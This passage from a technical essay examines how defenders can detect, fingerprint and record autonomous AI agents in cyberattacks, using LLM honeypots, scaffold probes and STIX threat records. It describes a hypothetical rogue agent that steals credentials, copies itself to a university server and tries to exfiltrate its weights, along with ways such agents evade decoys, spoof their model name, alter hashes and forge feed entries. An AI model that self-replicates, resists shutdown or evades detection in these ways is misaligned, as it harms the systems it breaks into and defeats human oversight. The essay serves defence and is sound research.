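New models are another difficulty. Seed-2.0-Lite was among the easiest models to recognise when the training data included it. When the researchers left it out, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging it as unfamiliar on three of the four task sets. This would have mattered at Hugging Face in July, because one of the intruding models was an unreleased prototype and no outsider could have had reference data for it.

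### Decoys

A decoy system, or honeypot, avoids much of the base-rate problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to it. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one run on ten internet addresses for Palisade Research, an AI safety group. The researchers hid instructions for language models to run an unusual command. They placed these in the login message, in the output of common commands and in some files.

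An ordinary attack script ignores such instructions. A person can follow them but needs several seconds to read them and type a reply. The researchers' own test agents, which used GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Response time helps distinguish agents from people but not from most scripts, which are just as fast.

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents, or roughly one per million. The true number could be lower, because one of the eight often took over ten seconds between commands and was more likely a person. It could also be higher, because an agent that ignored the hidden text would have been counted as a script. The decoys offered only remote login, so they provide little evidence about attacks on better-defended targets.

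Reworr has since helped develop a different kind of decoy. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes fake services that withhold something an intruder wants until it provides identifying information. One appears to hold credentials for electrical substations. To get them, the agent has to name the model it runs on and write several short documents, such as an entry for an operator's log. The researchers first look for a believable model name. If there is none, they compare the writing with samples from known models by counting short sequences of characters.

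The tests covered 15 models and seven kinds of attack task. Using the writing alone identified the right model in 36% to 54% of runs, compared with 7% for guessing. Using the model names that agents gave worked better, even though 46% of the 16,925 names belonged to another model, often a retired one. Taking the first valid name that wasn't on a list of common false ones gave the right model in 88% to 90% of runs on the two decoys that also collected writing. Combining both methods raised this to between 90% and 92%.

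An attacker can defeat the name test with a single instruction to give a false name. When the researchers gave six models this instruction, the name test's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%, while the writing test's hardly changed, from 81% to 77%. The writing test had reference samples for every model, scaffold and task in this experiment, though none from agents told to lie. Pasquini and colleagues suggest accepting a name only if the reference set includes that model, which brought overall accuracy back to 79%. However, all three false names in the experiment were of models outside the reference set, and an attacker who chose a name from inside it would get past this check.

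Another of their decoys identifies the scaffold without asking the agent any questions. Scaffolds process command output differently before the model reads it. Hermes Agent shortens certain kinds of access token, for example, and OpenClaw hides the password in a web address, while Claude Code changes neither. The decoy exposes three credentials and records which one the agent tries to use, and in what form. It also delays one reply for 150 seconds to measure when the scaffold times out, and checks whether several requests arrive together or one by one. These probes identified the right scaffold in 92% of runs across four scaffolds. Claude Code ran with only one model in this test, so its result may partly reflect the model.

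The newer experiments also suggest that the 2024 methods need updating. Pasquini and colleagues put a hidden instruction in a decoy, asking agents to report their model. None did so in 30 runs, and in the 21 runs analysed for suspicion, every agent recognised the text as a prompt injection. The agents still sent 27 messages to the address in the text, so a hidden instruction can reveal that a visitor is a language model even if it no longer reveals which one. Timing looks less dependable. In one published record, a Kimi K3 agent took three to nine seconds over each piece of writing, so a limit of 1.7 seconds would have classed it as a person.

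Attackers can also learn to spot decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite Rouxii, an attack agent that identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the clues to look for, and 19% of the time when it didn't.

Field data are still scarce. A small deployment of the new decoys has recorded real attacks, including one by DeepSeek-V4.1 in a scaffold the researchers hadn't prepared for, but they don't say how many. In another case, Palo Alto Networks identified an attacker's model and scaffold because the attacker had accidentally exposed its own logs and configuration files. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to fund research on honeypots for agents and to create incentives for companies to sell them.

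### Sequences of actions

A sequence of actions can remain a useful indicator after the agent changes its model. The self-replicating agents that Air and colleagues tested varied their tools, but they still had to break in, find credentials, get a model onto the machine and start it.

The Indicators of Behavior project, run by the Open Cybersecurity Alliance under OASIS, is meant for sharing such sequences. It uses extensions to STIX to describe a set of adversary behaviours, the analytics that detect each one, and the workflow for correlating the detections. An indicator for self-replication might have four steps:

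1. Someone logs in to a GPU server from an unfamiliar address.
2. A process searches the server for credentials.
3. More than 10 GB of model files arrive.
4. A new process begins to serve a model.

Engineers perform the last two steps whenever they deploy a model, so the indicator is informative only if all four happen on one machine within a limited time. A company would have to test it on its own normal activity before trusting it. The indicator also can't show whether anyone is directing the activity.

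Recognising a particular model from its sequences is a different task. Pasquini and colleagues report that Trace, a tool that examines the commands an agent types on a honeypot, identified the correct model family in 98% of sessions. It chose among only seven models, one per family, in a single scenario. LIDAR's results suggest that such a fingerprint can't be reduced to a short rule. In a typical correct identification, the most informative group of related behaviours supplied only 10% to 12% of the evidence, and 25 to 31 groups were needed to reach 80% of it. A feed could carry the four-step rule above in a few lines, but sharing a model's behavioural fingerprint would require distributing a classifier and its reference data.

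### Which of these can be a field

An agent that calls an API can change its model by editing one line of its configuration. It can also rewrite its own prompt and may be able to replace its scaffold. Because none of these is a permanent property of the agent, a record should state which model or scaffold was found, by what method and when, and it should allow several such findings for one agent.

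The hash of a weight file is stable enough for an ordinary field, since it always identifies the same file even if the agent switches to another. The parent model is a reasonable second field when an investigator has the files, because it can remain identifiable after fine-tuning and quantization. The scaffold is useful with a version number, as the probes that identify it rely on default settings that an update or a careful operator can change. Scores based on answers, traffic or actions are the least stable and belong in a record only with enough detail for a recipient to judge them.

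| Fingerprint | Method and version | Reference set | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Hash function; file format and bits per weight | Repository and revision that list the hash | None, only match or no match | When the investigator found the files |
| Answers | Tool, its version and its list of questions | Models and versions, with the scaffold if there was one | Similarity to the best and second-best match | When the questioning took place |
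| Encrypted traffic | Classifier version; point on the network; length of the time slices | Agents recorded, and whether unknown ones were in the test | Classifier's score and its false alarm rate | Start and end of the recording |
| Actions on a site or server | Classifier version; type of site or decoy | Models, scaffolds and tasks in the training data | Score, with the number of events behind it | First and last event |
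| Scaffold probes | Decoy version and the probes that gave a result | Scaffolds and versions with known defaults | All scaffolds that fit the results | When the agent visited |
| Sequence of actions | Detection rule and its version; steps in order | Normal activity used to test the rule | Steps matched and the rule's false alarm rate | First and last step |

Attribution depends on the reference set because many classifiers always name one of the models in it. In the web experiment by Lugoloobi and colleagues, the average score on one task set fell from 0.97 with two candidate models to 0.78 with fourteen, so a match is weaker evidence when there are more candidates. A classifier may also mistake a model released after the reference data were collected for an older related model. The record should therefore give the dates of both the reference set and the observation, and allow "unknown" as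 a result.

Scores from different tools aren't comparable. LIDAR's scores, for instance, rank the candidates but are not probabilities, so a sender shouldn't copy a score of 0.8 into the STIX confidence field as 80. Someone may also have forged the fingerprint. GhostPrint, a study cited by Wang and colleagues, shows that a provider can train a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint, and an attacker might do the same to cast suspicion on someone else's model.

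Recipients need the method field to describe how a decoy works so they can judge its results, but attackers who read the description can avoid the decoy. Pasquini and colleagues accept that each decoy loses value with use and have built software that designs new ones. An exchange could publish only an identifier for the decoy and let members look up the description privately.

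## A trial record of a rogue agent in STIX

An investigator with a wallet address, a key, two servers and a set of model files still has to combine them into one record. The following invented case tests how much of such a record STIX 2.1 can represent.

In August 2026 a two-person start-up launches an agent to run a web shop. The agent runs a fine-tuned open-weight model on a rented server and pays the rent from its own wallet. In October the founders fall out, stop answering email and never switch the agent off. The agent calls a larger model for difficult steps, using an API key that leaked from another company. At 02:10 on 14 November it logs in to a university's GPU server with a stolen password, and by 02:52 a second copy is running there. The university finds the copy two days later and writes the record with help from the hosting company and the API provider.

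To save space, the fragments below use short names instead of UUIDs and omit `spec_version`, `created` and `modified`, except where a version change matters.

### Servers, files and payments

The rented server takes three objects, all of them standard:

```json
[
  { "type": "infrastructure", "id": "infrastructure--rented",
    "name": "Rented server",
    "infrastructure_types": ["model-serving"] },
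  { "type": "ipv4-addr", "id": "ipv4-addr--rented",
    "value": "203.0.113.40" },
  { "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--1",
    "relationship_type": "consists-of",
    "source_ref": "infrastructure--rented",
    "target_ref": "ipv4-addr--rented",
    "start_time": "2026-08-03T00:00:00Z" }
]
```

The trial record puts the start of the rental on the link because OASIS reserves the infrastructure object's `first_seen` field for the first malicious activity, and for three months this server only ran a shop. The university coined the term `model-serving`, which the open vocabulary permits.

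The model files and the copy on the university's server come next:

```json
[
  { "type": "file", "id": "file--weights-01",
    "hashes": { "SHA-256": "9f2c...41ab" } },
  { "type": "malware", "id": "malware--shopkeeper",
    "name": "Shopkeeper", "is_family": false,
    "sample_refs": ["file--weights-01"] },
  { "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--2",
    "relationship_type": "hosts",
    "source_ref": "infrastructure--university",
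    "target_ref": "malware--shopkeeper",
    "start_time": "2026-11-14T02:52:00Z" }
]
```

The model comes in eleven files, but the record lists only one as a sample. OASIS requires all samples of a single malware instance to be the same binary data, which suits single-file programs but not this model. The university can attach the other ten files with the general `related-to` relationship.

Standard STIX objects cover only some of the remaining evidence. The wallet needs an outside extension. A user account object can hold the API key's public label, but a hash of the key also needs an extension. An ordinary attack pattern covers the copying of files onto the university's server, which matches ATT&CK's Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105).

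| Part of the case | Result | How |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, addresses, dates | Native | Infrastructure, IPv4 address, times on the links |
| Hashes of the weight files | Native | File objects |
| Break-in techniques | Native | Attack patterns with ATT&CK numbers |
| API key | Native for the label, extension for a hash | User account |
| Wallet | Extension | New observable type |
| Parent model and fingerprint scores | Extension | New fields on the file |
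| The agent itself | Extension | New object type; every existing one distorts it |
| Which copy made which | Native, without an agreed name | Relationship with a name the sender invents |
| Autonomy, and the basis for judging it | Extension | New fields |
| A near miss in October | Mostly extension | Draft incident suite |
| Modified copies of the model | Not expressible | STIX patterns have no test for similarity |
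| The agent's own aim | Not expressible | No ATT&CK or ATLAS tactic to cite |

### Actor or artefact

Calling the agent malware was a choice between poor fits.

| Type | What OASIS reserves it for | Problem here |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | "actual individuals, groups, or organizations believed to be operating with malicious intent" | The agent is none of these, and it was trying to keep a shop open |
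| Malware | Malicious code, usually inserted covertly, meant to harm or disrupt | The same files were ordinary software in August |
| Tool | Legitimate software that threat actors use | No threat actor is using it |
| Intrusion set | Behaviour and resources that a single organisation seems to orchestrate | No organisation is in charge |
| Identity | People, organisations and groups, or classes of these and of systems | Neutral, but without fields for samples or for first and last sightings |

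The choice also limits the links an analyst can draw. In OASIS's draft incident suite, malware, a tool or an identity can perform an event, but the standard link for attributing an incident leads only to a threat actor or an intrusion set. If the university records the agent as malware, it can record that the agent broke in but has no defined link for attributing the incident to it. The reverse is true if it records the agent as a threat actor. The university could create both objects, but a program that counts threats would then count the agent twice.

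Another problem with the threat actor type is that its `attributed-to` link points to the actor's real identity. An analyst who used the link to record the founders' connection with the agent would therefore be accusing the founders of the break-in.

Recording the agent as malware is probably less harmful for now than recording it as a threat actor. Malware still implies bad intent, but the recipient's software will at least look for files and servers instead of a motive. An extension can create a new object type for agents, which would be cleaner, but it can't widen the definition of a threat actor because extensions may not change what existing objects mean.

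### Copies and descendants

In STIX, a malware instance is a particular piece of binary data. Two identical copies running on two servers are therefore one object with two `hosts` links, and the links don't show that the first copy made the second.

With two servers the order of the dates settles the matter, but with more it doesn't. If the agent had reached ten servers, the record would give ten start times, and each new copy could have come from any of the earlier ones. The number of possible family trees is:

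1 × 2 × 3 × … × 9 = 362,880

Investigators need to know which tree is right, because it tells them which servers gave away passwords and which are still spreading copies.

OASIS lets senders invent relationship names, so the university can write this without any extension:

```json
{ "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--3",
  "relationship_type": "copied-itself-to",
  "source_ref": "infrastructure--rented",
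  "target_ref": "infrastructure--university",
  "start_time": "2026-11-14T02:52:00Z" }
```

Another victim might write `replicated-to`, and a search for one name would miss the other. The standard names don't help much. `variant-of` connects a modified program to the one it resembles, so it would suit a copy that had rewritten its scaffold but not an exact copy. `duplicate-of` means two records describe the same thing.

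`derived-from` seems to fit but is the riskiest choice. It relates the information in two records, and OASIS defines the target as based on the source, the opposite of how the phrase reads in English. Anyone who uses it for agents with the child as source and the parent as target will record the lineage backwards.

### Modified copies

The hash in the record won't match a quantized copy of the model. An extension can't fix this, because it can add object types and fields to STIX but can't add a similarity operator to the pattern language.

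dogesec, which also publishes the wallet extension, met this limit when it modelled malicious prompts. It defined a new observable type for a prompt, and an indicator that links the prompt to an ATLAS technique. The indicator's pattern matches one exact sentence, so a single changed word defeats it.

The design is still a useful precedent because it separates fact from judgement. The prompt's text goes in the observable, which anyone can check, and the presumed intent goes in the indicator, which an analyst may revise. An agent record could likewise put files, servers and times in one object and the assessment of who was in control in another.

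### Autonomy and the basis for judging it

STIX has no field for how autonomous an attacker was. The threat actor's `sophistication` field is not a good substitute, because it records the skill an attack requires. Guru and colleagues warn against judging AI-assisted attackers by technical sophistication, which they found to be a poor guide to the risk such attackers pose. The `confidence` field doesn't help either, because it records how sure the sender is of the data.

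A small extension to the event object could fill the gap:

```json
"modified": "2026-11-16T15:00:00.000Z",
"extensions": {
  "extension-definition--agent-control": {
    "extension_type": "property-extension",
    "performed_by": "agent-alone",
    "instruction": "unknown",
    "basis": "victim-logs"
  }
}
```

On 16 November the university has only its own logs, which would look the same whether or not someone elsewhere was giving the agent orders. If the hosting company traces the founders on 20 November and they deny ordering the break-in, the university reissues the event with a later `modified` time and changes `instruction` to "uninstructed" and `basis` to "operator-statement".

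The `basis` field matters most here because it lets a recipient see whether "uninstructed" rests on the founders' denial or on a log of the agent's prompts and reasoning. The denial is weaker evidence, since the founders could be liable for a break-in they had ordered.

### The October near miss

Suppose the founders' logs also show that in early October, while they were still in charge, the agent tried to copy its weights to an outside machine. The transfer failed because that machine's disk was full. The founders saw the error and did nothing.

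Under the October guidance from the US agencies, this would probably count as a near miss. In standard STIX, the founders can record it only as prose, but the draft incident suite at least lets them record an event that harmed no systems.

However, the required `determination` field has no value that quite fits the October attempt. The closest in its closed list is "blocked", which the draft illustrates with a filter stopping phishing emails, so a search for blocked incidents would return the attempt among thousands of junk messages. The suite defines incidents as covering both potential and actual impacts, but its Impact object has no field to distinguish them. The founders also can't record that a full disk stopped the attempt, because the suite's link for what blocked an event accepts only a task that somebody performed.

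The list of incident types is open, so senders could agree to use "agent-near-miss" as a type without changing the draft.

### An aim without a tactic

ATT&CK already has numbers for most of what the agent did at the university, but not for its reason for doing it. Version 20 of ATT&CK has 15 tactics, all of them steps in attacking somebody. Persistence means keeping access to a victim's system, whereas this agent was trying to keep itself running. ATT&CK also treats renting a server as preparation for an attack, but this agent rented one to sell goods. ATLAS has the same problem because it defines every tactic in terms of an adversary.

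ATLAS could add the technique before ATT&CK, because its maturity levels let MITRE list a technique as Feasible on laboratory evidence alone. The self-replication experiment by Air and colleagues would qualify, whereas ATT&CK would normally require a real case. The definition would also need careful wording. If it covered "an adversary, or an agent acting without instruction", the university could cite the technique without claiming that there was an attacker.

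Defenders could also practice using such an entry before they need it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has begun to write playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. Running a playbook for self-copying would show a company whether its monitoring detects 54 GB of model files arriving at night.

### An extension, a new format, or neither

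The case for extending STIX is that organisations already have platforms that read it and servers that support TAXII, and a program that doesn't recognise the new fields can still use the addresses and hashes. Unofficial fields can work, as they do in ATT&CK. Its STIX data includes private properties such as `x_mitre_version`, which appear throughout the changelog kept by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, and security products handle them because MITRE's catalogue is in wide demand.

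Official adoption is slow. In *Incident/Event*, an entry in the OASIS committee's issue tracker, Davidson marked incident and event objects for STIX 2.1 in November 2017. In the April 2025 text, Incident is still a stub and Event is absent. Under OASIS's draft policy, the committee also expects an extension in its common repository to have a schema, a definition object, documentation, worked examples and preferably code for the committee's Python library, with tests.

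Private extensions avoid the wait but fragment the data. If six AI providers each define their own fields for autonomy, a recipient has to support all six, or somebody has to write up to 15 mappings between them. Some mappings would be impossible, because one provider may record "agent-alone" for each step while another records "90% automated" for the whole attack, and neither value can be converted into the other. The draft policy doesn't prevent this, since it allows several extensions for the same concept to be candidates at once. MITRE's private fields don't have this problem because only MITRE writes them.

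A separate alert format, like the one Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose, would not have to work around a stub object or definitions that assume an adversary. Its designers could make the instruction field mandatory, since producers leave optional fields empty. They could also write it for hosting companies and payment services, many of which have no reason to learn STIX. TAXII could deliver the alerts, since OASIS (2021) describes it as designed for STIX but not limited to it. However, every firewall and threat intelligence platform would need new software to read the same IP addresses it can read today. A sensible design also doesn't guarantee adoption, since IODEF and OpenIOC were sensible formats and neither became the common one.

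There is a good case for doing without a new schema. Nobody has yet reported an agent like the one in this example, and a schema written before the first case could easily have the wrong fields. The most helpful values in the summer's incidents were a package name and some account names, which need no new object. Conventions could cover much of the rest: one agreed relationship name, one incident type, a few labels and a note in prose. The OASIS (2022) best practice guide already advises groups that trust each other to restrict what content they allow, so an exchange could impose such rules on its members immediately.

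Conventions are not enough to measure how often agents do this without anyone's instruction, which is the most important question for AI safety. OASIS lets each group decide what its labels mean and lets recipients ignore them, and incidents described in prose are hard to count. After ten years of records, researchers could still be unable to tell rogue agents from agents directed by criminals.

The trial record supports using one shared extension for what is specific to agents and conventions for everything else. Six of the record's twelve parts need an extension at least in part, but two of those, the wallet and the key hash, are also useful against ordinary criminals. The additions specific to agents are few: an object type, a handful of fields for control and fingerprints, and an agreed name for copying. An extension of that size is worth having before the first real case. A separate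 alert could then serve as a readable cover page, with the STIX bundle attached. This depends on the large AI providers adopting the same extension. If they won't, conventions alone would be better than six private schemas.

### Agents that read the feed

A rogue agent with internet access can read a public feed as easily as a defender. If Shopkeeper finds its wallet or the hash of its weights listed there, it can move the money or change one byte in each file so that the hash no longer matches.

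The agent may also receive a new record before a firm does, because TAXII clients get new records only when they request them. The average delay is half the interval between requests, so an agent that checks every ten minutes receives a new record after about five minutes, while a firm that checks once a day receives it after about twelve hours.

An exchange can respond by limiting a collection to members who log in, marking records as not for publication, and withholding the fields that explain how a decoy or fingerprint works. However, the agent in this case relies on stolen passwords and keys, and if it breaks into a member's network, it may find the login for the feed there. Restricting access also keeps out small firms, which have the fewest other sources.

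Timing the publication protects some kinds of record better. Publishing an indicator for blocking warns the agent, but publishing one for searching old logs does little harm, because the agent can't erase its traces from other companies' records or from a blockchain. The server's address could therefore be handled like a stolen key, reported privately to the hosting company first and published once the company has shut down the machine.

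Defenders' AI agents will also read these feeds. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense plans an ATLAS AI Agent that will draw on its graph of ATLAS data. Every type of STIX domain object used here allows free text, so whoever writes a record could hide instructions for such an agent in the description. Software should treat those fields as untrusted data, as it would a web page.

### False entries

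Someone could also put false records into the feed. A company might list a rival's server, or an agent might report a large cloud company's addresses so that defenders who automatically block listed addresses lose access to its services.

Forging a change to a true record could be worse. Only the creator of a STIX object may update or revoke it, but the format doesn't enforce this rule. The field that names the creator is optional and anyone can fill it in, and the properties common to all STIX objects include no signature. Shopkeeper could submit a copy of the university's indicator with a later `modified` time and `revoked` set to true. Revocation is permanent, and in OASIS's example of a recipient's workflow, the recipient deletes the object and ignores an older version that arrives afterwards. A recipient that doesn't check the sender would lose the indicator for good. A forged update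 dated 2036 would have a similar effect, because recipients treat the version with the latest date as current and would disregard the university's real corrections for ten years.

To address this, the exchange can require each member to sign its bundles and can reject any update whose signature doesn't match that of the original. The signature has to travel with the record, because organisations that pass an object on unchanged must leave the creator's name in place, and without a signature the next recipient can't tell whether the object was changed. A signature links a record to a member but doesn't show that the record is true, and a member whose signing key has been stolen will be wrongly blamed for records signed with it.

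Sightings can test the content. If 30 firms search for an address and five find it beside the same model files, the original report is probably sound. Firms that find nothing can report a sighting with a count of zero, and those that think the entry is wrong can publish an Opinion object with their reasons. But an attacker who controls ten accounts can produce ten sightings, so the exchange should count verified organisations rather than messages. It also shouldn't require a second source for every entry. Li and colleagues found that most indicators appear in only one feed, so a two-source rule would discard most of the true ones along with the false ones.

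Expiry dates limit the damage from false entries that get through. An exchange can make the end date compulsory, and a false entry that expires after 48 hours can block a legitimate business for two days at most, unless somebody renews it. For entries that are signed but not yet confirmed, the recipient's firewall could raise an alarm without blocking anything. An analyst can deal with an alarm for a wrongly listed address in a few minutes, whereas a block could cut a hospital off from a supplier.
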